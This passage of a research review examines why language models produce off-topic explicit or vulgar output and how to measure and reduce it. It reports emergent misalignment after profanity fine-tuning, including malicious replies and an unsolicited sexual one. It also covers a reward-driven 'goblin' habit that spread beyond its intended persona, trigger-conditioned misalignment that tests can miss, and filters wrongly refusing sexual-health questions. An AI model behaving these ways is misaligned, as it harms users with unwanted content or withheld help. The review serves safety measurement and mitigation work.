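The researcher instead collected a model's answers to prompts about random Wikipedia topics, then had another model add frequent swear words without changing the facts. About 2,000 answers remained after screening. The researcher trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on the rewritten answers and another on the originals, then asked both the questions that Betley and colleagues had used.

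The automatic judge kept marking harmless swearing as misaligned, even after instructions to ignore it, so the researcher read the 75 worst-rated replies. The researcher classed 10 as malicious and two as merely selfish, and most of the rest sounded like someone who swears a lot. The model trained on plain answers gave no malicious replies.

One of the replies was crudely sexual. In response to an offer to grant a single wish, the model produced a request for help finding a woman, whom it described in terms of sex acts. Nothing in the question called for sexual content, so this is a fairly clear case of off-topic explicit output after training on data meant to be factual.

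It is also a single reply, and the researcher didn't count sexual replies. A simpler possible explanation than a change of character is that many swear words are sexual, so once the model has written one, an explicit continuation becomes more likely, as it would in any crude text. The researcher suggests checking this by having the original model continue the replies from the first swear word.

In a follow-up (*megasilverfist's shortform*), megasilverfist reports that training on profanity shifts a model's internal activity in a different direction from other emergent misalignment. If so, a repair designed for one kind might not work on the other. The same researcher also reports reproducing the insecure-code effect in Llama 3.1 8B. This doesn't fit well with *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), which states that within the Llama 3 and Qwen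 2.5 families the effect occurs only in coding models.

*Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?* reports that training a model on data about excrement produced emergent misalignment at the first attempt. In *Position* (2026), a model trained on scatological preferences gave 47 misaligned replies out of 1,039 coherent ones (4.5%), and a model trained on aesthetic preferences gave 54 out of 918 (5.9%). The crude subject was evidently no worse than a harmless one, which counts against the idea that vulgarity itself causes the misalignment.

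None of these experiments used sexual scenes as training data, and none of the write-ups report how often the resulting models gave sexual replies. The researcher who trained on profanity hoped to run a version with sexual content, but was less confident about it than about the other planned tests.

### How goblins spread through ChatGPT

The best-documented case of a rewarded habit spreading is harmless. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why its models kept mentioning goblins and gremlins in metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%.

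ChatGPT used to have an optional "Nerdy" personality, with instructions to be playful. It accounted for 2.5% of replies but 66.7% of goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many per reply as in the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI had used a separate reward to train the model to adopt this personality. In 76.2% of the datasets staff checked, that reward tended to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins than to other answers to the same problems.

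The reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but during training, mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion without them. The parameters that made goblins more likely with the instructions evidently had the same effect without them.

Reusing the model's own replies as training data can then reinforce a habit. Suppose such replies supply a share $f$ of the next round of fine-tuning data, the rest contains no goblins, and selecting well-rated replies multiplies the share that mention goblins by $k$. If the next model reproduces the share $s$ in its data, then

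$$s_{n+1} = f k\, s_n$$

The habit grows whenever $fk$ is above 1. With $f = 0.5$ and $k = 3$, it becomes 1.5 times as common with each round, and about 7.6 times as common after five rounds.

OpenAI found many examples with goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. That model never had the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did. Its training had started before anyone found the cause. OpenAI has since removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data. OpenAI also added an instruction for GPT-5.5 in Codex to suppress the creature words.

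This is a company's account of its own closed models, so outsiders can't check it. The comparison with and without the Nerdy instructions is still good evidence that the habit spread. Goblins were easy to notice and count, but a habit of mild innuendo could spread the same way and be much harder to find with a word search.

### Role-play fine-tunes and merged models

Many people want explicit fiction from language models. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) classed more than a quarter of the fiction prompts it studied as sexually explicit and describes that figure as an underestimate. Someone can fine-tune an open-weight model on erotic role-play to write such fiction better, then use the same model to summarise email or write code. None of the experiments above tested a model like this, so applying their results to it is an inference.

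Betley and colleagues' comparisons give some reason to expect that training on erotic role-play would spread little explicit output to unrelated tasks. Training on flawed code caused no broad misalignment when the user in the examples had asked for the flaws, and in most erotic role-play the user likewise asks for the scene. Training a model to comply with harmful requests didn't make it misbehave elsewhere either. By analogy, a role-play model would write explicit scenes more readily when asked but would still answer a spreadsheet question normally.

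The goblin example suggests that a habit can spread beyond the instructions it was trained with. The Nerdy instructions also asked for a playful style, yet goblin mentions still increased for users who hadn't chosen that personality. They rose by the same proportion as they did for Nerdy users, so a behaviour that was rare without the instructions could remain rare. If role-play training made explicit replies to ordinary requests 100 times as common, and they started at one in a million, they would occur once in 10,000 replies. A person who uses the model a few times a day might never see one, while a company that processes a million documents would get about 100.

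Whether this training leads to explicit output in other tasks probably depends a lot on who raises the subject of sex in the training conversations. If the user always does, the model learns to follow the user's lead, but if the model's character often raises it first, the data contains examples of unsolicited advances and the comparison with requested code no longer holds.

The type of request should also matter. Betley and colleagues found more misaligned answers when they asked for a code format like that of the training data. A role-play model would then be more likely to produce sexual content in a personal, chatty exchange, such as the one in which Inkling's sexual advance appeared, than when sorting a table. Betley and colleagues also produced models that were misaligned only when the message contained a trigger, such as a specific word, and tests without the trigger would have missed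 the problem. A role-play model might similarly produce explicit output only after it receives a description of a character to play.

Merging can carry role-play training into a model whose user never chose it. In the simplest kind of merge, someone takes two fine-tuned versions of the same base model and averages their parameters:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{assistant}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{role-play}}$$

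Suppose the assistant gives an explicit reply to one ordinary request in a million and the role-play model to one in 100. Suppose also that the logarithm of the odds changes in proportion to the parameters, which is at best roughly true of real models. The merged model's rates would then be:

| Role-play share of the merge ($\alpha$) | Explicit replies to ordinary requests |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 1,000,000 |
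| 25% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 50% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 75% | 1 in 1,000 |

An equal merge of the role-play model and the assistant would produce explicit replies 100 times less often than the role-play model, but still 100 times more often than the assistant. A quick trial might well miss them. Further fine-tuning on ordinary tasks could lower the rate again, as 120 examples of secure code did for GPT-4o, but training another model on the merged model's replies could make that model produce explicit replies too.

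## Explicit words added in translation, transcription and runaway text

A model can add explicit words even if nobody has fine-tuned it on anything sexual. When the input provides little information, the model produces text that was common in its training data, which can include explicit text. This can happen when a sentence to translate contains a single unfamiliar word, when a recording contains a silence, or when the model is given no request at all.

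Bayes' rule describes this. Suppose a speech-recognition model has to decide whether a sound $x$ was the word "beach" ($b$) or a vulgar word that sounds like it ($v$):

$$\frac{P(v \mid x)}{P(b \mid x)} = \frac{P(x \mid v)}{P(x \mid b)} \times \frac{P(v)}{P(b)}$$

The ratio $P(x \mid v)/P(x \mid b)$ compares how well the sound fits the two words, and $P(v)/P(b)$ compares how common they were in the training data. If, for example, "beach" was 100 times as common as the vulgar word and a clear recording of "beach" fits it 1,000 times better, the odds of the vulgar word are 1 to 100,000. If loud music makes both words fit equally well, the odds rise to 1 to 100, the same as the ratio in the training data.

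Software that always picks the most probable word would write "beach" in both cases. A model with a gap to fill therefore tends to produce stock phrases. Explicit text can appear only if the software draws a less likely word at random or if explicit text is the most common continuation in that situation.

### Translation

Translation models learn from pairs of sentences that mean the same thing in two languages. Human translations are scarce for most languages, so developers also mine pairs from the web. A program converts each sentence into a list of numbers, with similar lists for sentences of similar meaning in any language, and pairs the sentences whose lists are closest. Some matches are wrong. For example, an English sentence about a kitten could be paired with a line from a French pornography site, because a French word for a female cat is also a vulgar word for the vulva. A few bad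 pairs can determine how a model translates a rare word, though they have little effect on a word that occurs in millions of good pairs.

*No Language Left Behind* (2022) introduced NLLB, Meta's open-weight translation model, along with lists of toxic words in 200 languages. The lists cover swearing, insults, hate speech, pornographic terms and some body parts. In *Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale*, Costa-jussà, Smith and colleagues (2022) used these lists to measure added toxicity, which appears in a translation but not in the original. They had NLLB translate 472,991 English sentences into 164 languages. The sentences, such as "I am a disabled parent", were built from templates, and none contained a listed word.

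On average, 0.36% of the translations contained a word flagged as toxic. The rate was below 1% in all but 13 languages and above 2% in six (Luo, Tswana, Yoruba, Southwestern Dinka, Indonesian and Tok Pisin). The researchers excluded languages above 5% because they judged those languages' word lists to be faulty. Native speakers checked the flagged translations in eight languages. They confirmed that all 1,827 in Spanish were toxic but found that 29 of the 49 in Simplified Chinese were false alarms.

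Made-up words such as "blicket" provide the best evidence that a model relies on something other than the input when the input is meaningless. Sentences with these words had toxic translations 3.0% of the time, about eight times the average. Not all of the words are meaningless, though. "Doff" resembles "dof", South African slang for "stupid", and the model often gave it a toxic translation, perhaps because it had learned the slang.

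Costa-jussà and colleagues also estimated how much each translated word depended on the English sentence rather than on the part of the translation already written. They treated a dependence below 40% as a sign that the model was making something up. Among words that translated the description of a person, 54% of the toxic ones fell below that level, compared with 45% of the others. Weak dependence on the input therefore explains only part of the problem. The cat word in the French translation of "I love being chubby" corresponded to nothing in the English. But the model also turned "gangly" into a Catalan insult, which is a mistranslation, and "queer" into a Spanish slur, which has roughly the right meaning but the wrong tone.

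The study doesn't count sexual words separately, and it used sentences that trigger the problem unusually often. On FLORES-200, a standard set of more formal sentences, the same checks confirmed only five toxic items across all eight languages.

If mismatched pairs are a cause, removing them should reduce the number of explicit words added. Costa-jussà and colleagues trained small models for the same eight languages, with and without a filter that drops a pair when its two sides contain different numbers of listed words. With the filter, the total toxicity count fell by 89%, from 17,080 to 1,853. The unfiltered French model accounted for 7,168 of the 17,080 and also translated much worse than the filtered models, so something else may have gone wrong with it. In the other seven languages, the count fell by 91% and translation quality barely changed.

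A stricter filter, which dropped every pair with a listed word on either side, lowered the total only slightly more, to 1,304. The milder filter seems preferable because it keeps pairs whose two sides are equally explicit, so a model can still learn to translate explicit passages that users supply. However, the filters and the count use the same word lists, so they would all miss explicit wording that isn't on the lists.

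NLLB is a 2022 model that Meta built only for translation, so these rates shouldn't be applied to the general language models that people now use to translate. Those models learn mostly from running text, so a few mismatched translation pairs should affect them less, but an unfamiliar word can still lead them to produce the wrong one. When asked to repeat or explain one Chinese spam phrase, GPT models responded with a different one.

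### Transcription

OpenAI's Whisper, an open-weight speech-recognition model, works like a language model, except that it predicts each token from the recording as well as from the transcript so far. During a silence, the recording contains no words, but Whisper can still predict the next token from the transcript.

Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Careless Whisper*, tested the version of Whisper that OpenAI offered as an online service in 2023 on 13,140 recordings, about ten seconds long on average, from interviews with 437 people. Some of the speakers had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke and can cause long pauses. The researchers transcribed the recordings in April and again in May, then checked by hand the cases in which the two transcripts differed and contained more words than a human transcript. They confirmed invented passages in 187 recordings, or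 1.4%. This method would have missed any invention that Whisper repeated word for word, so the true rate may be higher. Invented passages were more common for people whose recordings contained a larger share of silence.

The researchers judged 38% of the invented passages, about 71, to be harmful. They sorted the harms into nine types, including physical violence, made-up illnesses, links to websites and sexual innuendo. Because the 38% covers all nine types, sexual passages appeared in fewer than one recording in 185.

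Neither of the two sexual examples in *Careless Whisper* is graphic enough to count as explicit. One ends in a broken phrase that includes the word "Sexuality". In the other, the speaker says a girl called her father to get a cat down from a tree, and Whisper adds a sentence about sexual touching. The paper also includes another transcript of the same words, in which Whisper invents the ending "That's my daughter." The sexual sentence was therefore one of several continuations Whisper could produce at that point.

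Invented text can also take its subject from the transcript so far. In *Does Whisper understand Swiss German?* (2024), four of 16 transcripts of whole conversations contained invented sentences. When one speaker was describing her mother's death, Whisper added a remark about a much-loved wife. Another transcript ended with a subtitler's credit, presumably because training videos showed such credits after the talking had stopped.

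When a recording contains no speech, the invented text is mostly stock phrases of this kind. In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025), Whisper large-v3 produced text for 40.3% of such recordings. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) describes such text as often consisting of repeated acknowledgments, subtitle phrases, fillers, applause markers and animal sounds. None of these is sexual, as one would expect if recordings without speech mostly trigger the most common fillers.

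Rates from different studies aren't comparable, because they depend heavily on the sounds tested. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) reports a rate of 86.88% for the same version of Whisper on its own test set. Shifting the model's internal activity reduced this to 27.33%, with a small loss of accuracy on real speech. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) reports a reduction of more than 80% with no loss of accuracy.

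Newer speech models also invent text. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) tested several on noise recordings. Alibaba's Qwen3-ASR invented text for 25.2% of the files, and a fine-tuned version of the older Qwen2-Audio did so for 35.5%. The paper's own model, which learns to recognise when a signal is too uncertain to transcribe, did so for 4.5%. These rates include all invented text, from a stray "thank you" to a sexual sentence, so they can't show whether sexual inventions have become rarer.

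Models trained on Whisper's output can also inherit its tendency to hallucinate. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) points out that developers trained Distil-Whisper and Kotoba-Whisper on Whisper-generated transcripts. Such models don't necessarily inherit the problem, though, since *Calm-Whisper* cites a finding that Distil-Whisper hallucinates less than the original on long recordings.

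Unclear speech may be a bigger source of vulgar words than silence, because the sound narrows the choice to a few similar words, and one of them may be vulgar. *'Beach' to 'Bitch'* (2022) examined automatic transcripts of children's videos on YouTube. Nearly one video in ten had at least one highly inappropriate word in the transcript from Google or Amazon. Two people listened to the clips and found that nobody had said any of these words. They identified background music, songs, baby talk, children's voices and non-native speakers as likely causes. Both services were closed and commercial, and have presumably changed since, but the problem isn't specific to closed models.

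### Runaway text

Runaway text is what a model writes when nothing in the input tells it what to write about. *RealToxicityPrompts* provides the historical baseline, with 10,000 short texts from each of several early language models, generated from only a starting symbol or code. Perspective API scored each text from 0 to 1, with 0.5 or more counting as toxic.

In any 25 of GPT-2's texts, the chance of at least one toxic text was 33%. If $q$ is the chance that a single text is toxic, then

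$$1-(1-q)^{25} = 0.33$$

and $q$ is about 1.6%. To see how far this depended on training data, the researchers gave GPT-2 further training on about 150,000 web documents. With documents chosen for low toxicity, the 33% fell to 9%, which means about 0.4% of single texts. With highly toxic ones, it rose to 93%, or about 10% of single texts. Forbidding GPT-2 to write the words on C4's block list lowered the 33% only to 27%.

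Comparisons between models show the same pattern. GPT-1, which was trained on a collection of books in which 9.1% of sampled sentences were toxic, produced toxic text sooner than the other models. The model CTRL starts each text with a code for a type of source. With the code for Wikipedia, its output was clearly less toxic than that of the other models, so a single code was enough to change its default output.

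*RealToxicityPrompts* gives no separate rate for sexual output. But two of its four examples of toxic text from GPT-3 read like advertisements for pornography. The researchers picked these examples because they were toxic, so the proportion means nothing, but they do show that GPT-3 could produce such text with no prompt. Perspective API also labelled 4.4% of the documents in GPT-2's training data as sexual, although OpenAI had excluded links from sexually explicit forums on Reddit. (The label covers any reference to sexual acts or body parts, so it is broader than explicit content.)

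In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, Kwon and Zou (2026) applied the same idea to 16 open-weight models from the gpt-oss, DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen families. They used 36 almost empty prompts, such as "Actually," or a single full stop, and collected 16,000 texts of up to 4,096 tokens from each model. They left out the chat format, the markers that normally label the user's message and the start of the assistant's reply.

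The gpt-oss models wrote about programming in 27.1% of their texts and mathematics in 24.6%. Llama tended to write about literature, DeepSeek wrote about religion more often than the others, and Qwen often produced multiple-choice exam questions. In 6.8% of all texts, the model got stuck repeating the same text, such as empty code blocks, polite closing remarks or links to social media accounts.

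Kwon and Zou don't report any explicit text, but this is only weak evidence that there was none. They sorted the texts by field, such as mathematics or literature, so an explicit story could have counted as literature. They used gpt-oss-120b to assign the labels and excluded the 3.8% of texts that came back as "unknown" or "failed", which might include explicit texts that the model declined to label. They also removed sensitive words from the data they published, so a search of it would miss some cases. Someone could instead rerun their public code and check the new output. Finding no explicit texts among 256,000 would suggest a rate below about one in 85,000.

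The output reflects both pretraining and fine-tuning. Fine-tuning had already changed the weights of all 16 models, and phrases such as "let me know" and "feel free to" are traces of it. *What do LLMs think when you don't tell them what to think* (2026), a summary of the study from Together AI, where both researchers work, is therefore only partly right to describe the method as a glimpse of the model before alignment and prompting take over.

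Chatbot users would rarely see runaway text like this. When Kwon and Zou put the same prompts into the usual chat format, the models often replied with a short question about what the user wanted. But a program that omits that format and sends the model an empty field would recreate the experiment's conditions.

### What fills the gap

| Case | What the input lacked | What filled the gap | Sexual text |
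|---|---|---|---|
| Translation with NLLB | A familiar meaning for a word | Words learned from other sentence pairs | Some vulgar terms, not counted separately |
| Transcription with Whisper | Audible speech | Subtitle phrases, or a continuation of the transcript | Innuendo in fewer than 1 in 185 recordings |
| Runaway text, models up to 2020 | Any topic | Typical web pages and books | Pornographic advertising among the examples |
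| Runaway text, recent models | Any topic, and the chat format | Code, mathematics, fiction, exam questions | None reported |

A model can add more text when the gap in its input is larger. A translation model still has the rest of the sentence to work from, so it may get only one word wrong. Whisper can add a whole sentence during a pause. A model with an almost empty prompt has no surrounding text to return to. In Kwon and Zou's experiment, most of the texts that got stuck repeating continued until they reached the length limit.

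When a model fills a gap, it also seems to produce text from similar situations in training, and that text may differ a lot from the training data as a whole. Subtitle credits make up a tiny part of all transcripts, but they are probably common where nobody is speaking. A developer who removes pornography from web pages could therefore still leave sexual captions over music or silence, and a transcription model would learn to fill pauses with them. The spam phrases in faulty tool calls seem instead to appear when training has barely covered a token.

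## Measuring and reducing off-topic explicit output

Suppose a team sends a model 3,000 ordinary requests and gets no explicit reply. If the true rate is $p$ and the replies are independent, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^{3000}$, which is 5% when $p$ is about 0.1%. The team can therefore be 95% confident only that the rate is below about one in 1,000. At a rate just under that limit, a service that handles ten million requests a day would send nearly 10,000 explicit replies daily.

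If none of $n$ test replies contains off-topic explicit content, the 95% upper bound on its rate is about $3/n$. Lowering that bound to one in a million takes three million clean replies, all of which have to be checked. Estimating the rate takes even more. A sampling error of about 10% requires around 100 explicit replies, which means ten million replies in total if the rate is one in 100,000. The test requests must also resemble what users really ask, or the bound won't apply to actual use.

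### Estimating rare events with fewer replies

The overall rate is an average over all requests:

$$P(\text{explicit}) = \sum_x s(x)\,P(\text{explicit} \mid x)$$

Here $s(x)$ is the share of real requests that are $x$. A prompt search like the one Chowdhury and colleagues ran for WeirdChat finds requests with a high $P(\text{explicit} \mid x)$, but it doesn't measure $s(x)$. Jones and colleagues point out that such searches can find behaviour too rare to come up in use, and can also miss behaviour by searching the wrong kind of request or stopping before they find the request most likely to produce it.

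For a single request, importance sampling can reduce the number of replies needed. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, draw replies from an altered copy of the model that misbehaves more often, then correct for the alteration:

$$\hat P = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p(y_i \mid x)}{q(y_i \mid x)}\,h(y_i)$$

The original model gives reply $y_i$ probability $p$, and the altered copy gives it probability $q$. The value $h$ is 1 if a judge program marks the reply as bad and 0 otherwise. Suppose 10% of the copy's replies are explicit, and the original model is on average 10,000 times less likely to write them. The estimated rate of explicit replies from the original is then 1 in 100,000. A sample of 1,000 replies from the copy would contain about 100 explicit ones, while 1,000 from the original would almost certainly contain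 none.

Angell and colleagues tested this on 313 openly harmful requests and five open-weight models. The estimates roughly matched those from direct sampling but used a tenth to a twentieth as many replies. Their direct samples also show that checking only one reply per request can miss harmful output. With greedy decoding, Olmo 3 7B gave a harmful reply to 0.3% of the requests, but when the researchers drew 10,000 replies per request, 17.9% of the requests produced at least one harmful reply.

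The method needs the model's weights, which are available for open-weight models, a reliable judge, and many wordings of each request. For example, Phi-4, one of the models, had about a one-in-a-million chance of answering a certain request harmfully, but a paraphrase raised this to 19%. The researchers avoided typical innocent requests because misbehaviour would have been too rare to check against direct sampling. Off-topic explicit output is this kind of rare misbehaviour, so the method looks promising for it but is unproven.

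*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) avoids the altered copy. The program starts many replies at once and gives each an equal weight. It pauses them at intervals, groups similar ones, copies replies in sparse groups and drops some from crowded groups. A partial reply with a weight of 1% might become ten copies with 0.1% each, so the total stays the same. At the end, the program adds up the weights of the bad replies.

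At best, the method modestly reduced the number of stories needed. For one story opening and a very small model, direct sampling produced 13 toxic stories out of about a million, or 1.24 per 100,000. This benchmark rate is rough because it is based on so few toxic stories. For the same accuracy, the best version of the method needed a little under half as many stories as direct sampling, while a version guided only by the toxicity score of the unfinished story needed about 2.6 times as many. Even with the best version, estimates from 14,336 stories had a standard deviation of 2.0 per 100,000, which is larger than the rate being estimated.

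The method's other advantage may matter more for explicit text, because people disagree about where to draw the line. Using a different story opening, Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold so that over six times as many stories counted as toxic, and reused the old samples. Their estimates were off by 1% to 14%. Angell and colleagues' method came out 58% too low, because its altered copy had concentrated on the original, narrower target. (*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) adapts a related technique from particle simulation and applies it to a model's internal activity.)

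### Extrapolating to requests nobody has tested

These methods estimate the rate for requests a tester already has. To forecast the riskiest request in a much larger set, Jones and colleagues use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events. If $Q(n)$ is the probability of bad behaviour that only one request in $n$ exceeds, they assume that for large $n$

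$$-\ln Q(n) = K n^{-c}$$

where $K$ and $c$ are constants. They fit the line to the ten riskiest test requests and extend it. In an invented example, one request in 100 has at least a $10^{-8}$ chance of an explicit reply, and one in 1,000 has at least a $10^{-6}$ chance. The exponent has shrunk from 8 to 6, or to three quarters, and the formula makes it shrink by the same factor each time $n$ grows tenfold. One request in 10,000 should then reach $10^{-4.5}$ (about one in 32,000), and one in a million should reach $10^{-2.5}$ (about one in 340). A test of 1,000 requests would have given no hint of this without the extrapolation.

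Jones and colleagues forecast mainly whether models would reveal how to make dangerous substances. In forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value. Forecasts of the chance of at least one bad reply across all requests were worse, off by a factor of about 20 on average with 1,000 test requests. The researchers never extrapolated by more than three orders of magnitude and assumed that test requests and real ones come from the same source. A support team could come close to meeting that assumption by drawing its test set from its own logs, at least until it launches a new product.

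Much of this work measured the probability of one fixed sentence, which is quick to compute, but an explicit reply can take many forms. The tester would have to estimate the probability of an explicit reply to each request, by sampling or with one of the methods above, and errors in those estimates would carry over into the forecast.

### False alarms

All of these methods need a judge, and when the event is rare the judge's mistakes can swamp the result. Suppose one reply in 100,000 is explicit, and an output filter catches 99% of explicit replies and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless ones. The number of false alarms per true case is

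$$\frac{(1-p)F}{pR} = \frac{0.99999 \times 0.005}{0.00001 \times 0.99} \approx 505$$

where $R$ is the recall and $F$ the false-positive rate. On ten million replies a day, the filter flags 99 of the 100 explicit ones and about 50,000 harmless ones. Anyone who took the number of flags as a measurement would put the rate at 0.5%, about 500 times too high.

Counting flags is a poor way to detect even a change in the number of explicit replies. With 50,000 false alarms a day, the count varies by about 224 from day to day by chance. If the number of explicit replies doubled overnight, the filter would raise only 99 more flags, too few to stand out from that variation. Someone has to check at least a sample of the flagged replies.

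A stricter threshold reduces false alarms. If it lowered recall to 80% and the false-positive rate to 0.01%, the filter would catch 80 explicit replies a day and raise 1,000 false alarms, or about 12 per true case. Alternatively, a slower, more accurate program can recheck only the replies that the first filter flags. If it clears 99% of the false alarms and keeps 95% of the true cases, 500 harmless replies and 94 explicit ones remain flagged. This assumes that the two programs make unrelated mistakes, which is optimistic.

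Published scores rarely give the false-positive rate. A common measure is F1, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ as $2PR/(P+R)$. The filter in the example would have an F1 of 99% on a test set that was half explicit, but on real traffic its precision would be 0.2% and its F1 about 0.4%.

### What open filters can do

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) covers two open-weight filters that the company fine-tuned from its gpt-oss models. The operator writes a policy, such as "flag any sexual remark addressed to a customer", and the filter reasons about whether a text breaks it. The operator can change the policy without retraining the filter.

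| Model | Every policy label correct | F1, OpenAI's 2022 moderation set | F1, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |

The first column understates the filter's accuracy on each policy, because an answer counts as correct only if the filter gets every policy right. With five policies and independent errors, a filter that was right 86% of the time on each policy would score 47%.

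None of these scores is for sexual content alone. The document's "sexual/illicit" figures for the two filters, 0.925 and 0.918, are the share of the models' own chat replies that were safe when OpenAI used them as chatbots, which it advises against. HarmFormer has scores for sexual content, but they are for web pages, which differ from chat replies.

OpenAI says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, which can also be too slow and expensive to run on everything. In its own similar system, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to choose what the large one should examine, and sometimes lets the large one finish its check after the user has seen the reply. A check that finishes late is useful for monitoring but doesn't prevent the user from reading an explicit sentence.

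*What's Taboo for You?* (Ferrara, Picascia and colleagues, 2025) is consistent with the first limit. Linguists labeled 2,269 sentences as formal, informal, derogatory or taboo. Six small open-weight models, given only the category names, matched the linguists' labels on 35% to 52% of the sentences. The best of the simple classifiers trained on those labels did only slightly better. On taboo sentences, the highest F1 was 57% for the classifiers and 35% for the language models. This is only indirect evidence about explicit content, because "taboo" here covers all kinds of profanity and the language models had no written policy to follow.

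### Remedies at each stage

Off-topic explicit output can be reduced by changing the released model or by adding a control to the software that runs it. A software control usually keeps working when a team fine-tunes its own copy of the weights, but anyone else who downloads the model can leave the control out.

| Remedy | What it mainly reduces | Comes with the model | After someone fine-tunes the weights |
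|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaner training data | Sexual replies and stray phrases; requested explicit text less reliably | Yes | May last, but untested for sexual text |
| Cleaner vocabulary | Stray phrases | Yes | Lasts |
| Blocking polluted tokens | Stray phrases | No | Keeps working |
| Fixed grammar for tool calls | Stray phrases in tool calls | No | Keeps working |
| Training on innocent double meanings | Sexual replies to innocent requests | Yes | Can wear off |
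| Removing learned content | Requested explicit text | Yes | Often easy to reverse |
| Steering | Requested explicit text, in the test described below | No | May need adjusting |
| Output filter | All three kinds | No | Keeps working |

Only the developer can **clean the data and vocabulary**, and this has to happen before pretraining. After the developer removes a slogan from the vocabulary, the model can still spell it in smaller pieces, but this takes several unlikely steps instead of one. If the model has memorised the slogan, the later steps may be likely, so most of the protection comes from the first few characters.

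**Blocking polluted tokens.** Before choosing each token, the software can set the scores of listed tokens to minus infinity, which makes their probability zero. This keeps those tokens out of the output but doesn't fix the underlying fault. In the earlier example of a blocked marker, the lottery slogan received a tenth of the remaining probability. Blocking the slogan as well would shift its share to the other wrong tokens, and the tool call would still fail. Someone also has to check the list for mislabelled medical terms.

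**A fixed grammar** restricts the model to tokens that could continue a valid message. After the name of an order-lookup tool, it might permit only the marker that opens the instructions, then the field name, then eight digits, which leaves no place for a slogan. A free-text field, such as the contents of a file, can still contain anything, so a grammar would not have protected all of the file edit in the Codex incident. A faulty grammar could also make slogans more likely, because blocking the marker the model would otherwise write creates the condition suspected of letting them through. A team should therefore log how often the grammar blocks the model's most likely token, and investigate if this happens often at the markers.

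**Innocent requests with a double meaning.** Refusal training doesn't include messages like the one about grout, but a developer can add them. In a preference pair, the accepted reply would give cleaning advice and the rejected one would add a sexual advance. The examples should cover many subjects, and the developer should test on wordings found by a separate search. No published experiment seems to show how well this works for sexual replies. As with refusals, later fine-tuning on other data could undo the training.

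**Removing learned content,** usually called unlearning, tries to make a finished model lose an ability. A simple version minimises

$$L = L_{\text{keep}} - \lambda L_{\text{explicit}}$$

where both terms are the usual penalty for wrong predictions, one on ordinary text and one on explicit text, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. The minus sign rewards the model for predicting explicit text badly. Nothing limits how large that penalty can grow, and explicit prose consists of ordinary words, so too much of this training damages romance, medicine and eventually everything else. Like other safeguards added after pretraining, unlearning is often quick to undo. It also aims at the wrong target for this purpose, since a model that can't write a graphic scene can still make an unwanted advance.

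### Steering, and what the best test measured

*Prototype Language Models* describes the most direct test of steering on sexual text. In this design, each component, called a prototype, adds a fixed pattern to the scores of the next token. To suppress a set $S$ of prototypes, Ley and colleagues change the scores by

$$\Delta z = \alpha \sum_{p \in S} a_p\, W p$$

where $a_p$ is how active prototype $p$ is, $Wp$ is its pattern, and $\alpha$ is the strength. They set $\alpha$ to −5. If a prototype was adding 0.4 to the score of a graphic word, steering subtracts 2.0, which makes the odds of that word about seven times lower.

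The researchers searched the most favoured words of 16,384 prototypes for sexual keywords and found 86 matches. They then generated 50,000 pairs of texts, one with suppression and one without, and had another model rate each text from 0 (little or no sexual content) to 2 (a concrete sexual situation). Suppression lowered the average from 0.668 to 0.154. Writing quality, also rated from 0 to 2, stayed at about 1.0. At a strength of −20, sexual content almost disappeared, but the writing became much worse.

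Most of the improvement in the average scores came from texts that wouldn't count as explicit content. Only 555 of the original texts scored 2, and none did after steering. Another 32,275 scored 1, a category that includes clinical, survey and policy-style discussion of sex, and steering lowered 83% of these to 0. The 86 prototypes also include one for writing about gender and sexuality, with "woman", "transgender" and "lesbian" among its top words, and one for sexual health. Ley and colleagues acknowledge that the keyword search flagged some general language about gender.

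Of the 17,170 texts that were harmless before steering, 15,110 stayed harmless. The other 2,060 scored higher after steering and make up about a quarter of the remaining sexual texts. These increases are probably chance, because any intervention during generation changes how the text continues, and the prompts all invited sexual content (one was "The pornographic material showed"). Because of those prompts, the experiment doesn't show whether steering would prevent a rare sexual advance in an answer about an unrelated topic such as grout.

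Prototype suppression works only in models built this way. It costs little to run, but an operator has to switch it on.

### Refusals and silent softening

An average false-positive rate can hide a much higher rate for some users. Suppose 2% of messages to an online pharmacy concern sexual health, and the filter wrongly blocks 20% of the replies to those and 0.1% of the rest. Its overall false-positive rate is only about 0.5%, but one in five customers who ask about thrush or contraception gets no answer. Law firms have the same problem with harassment complaints, and publishers have it with novels. Teams should measure false positives separately for such topics.

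Ferrara and colleagues measured a change that, unlike a refusal, users can easily miss. They collected 23,347 English web sentences containing slang, slurs and sexual terms, and asked GPT-4o-mini to paraphrase each one three times, with no instruction about tone. The model refused in 232 of 70,041 attempts, or 0.3%.

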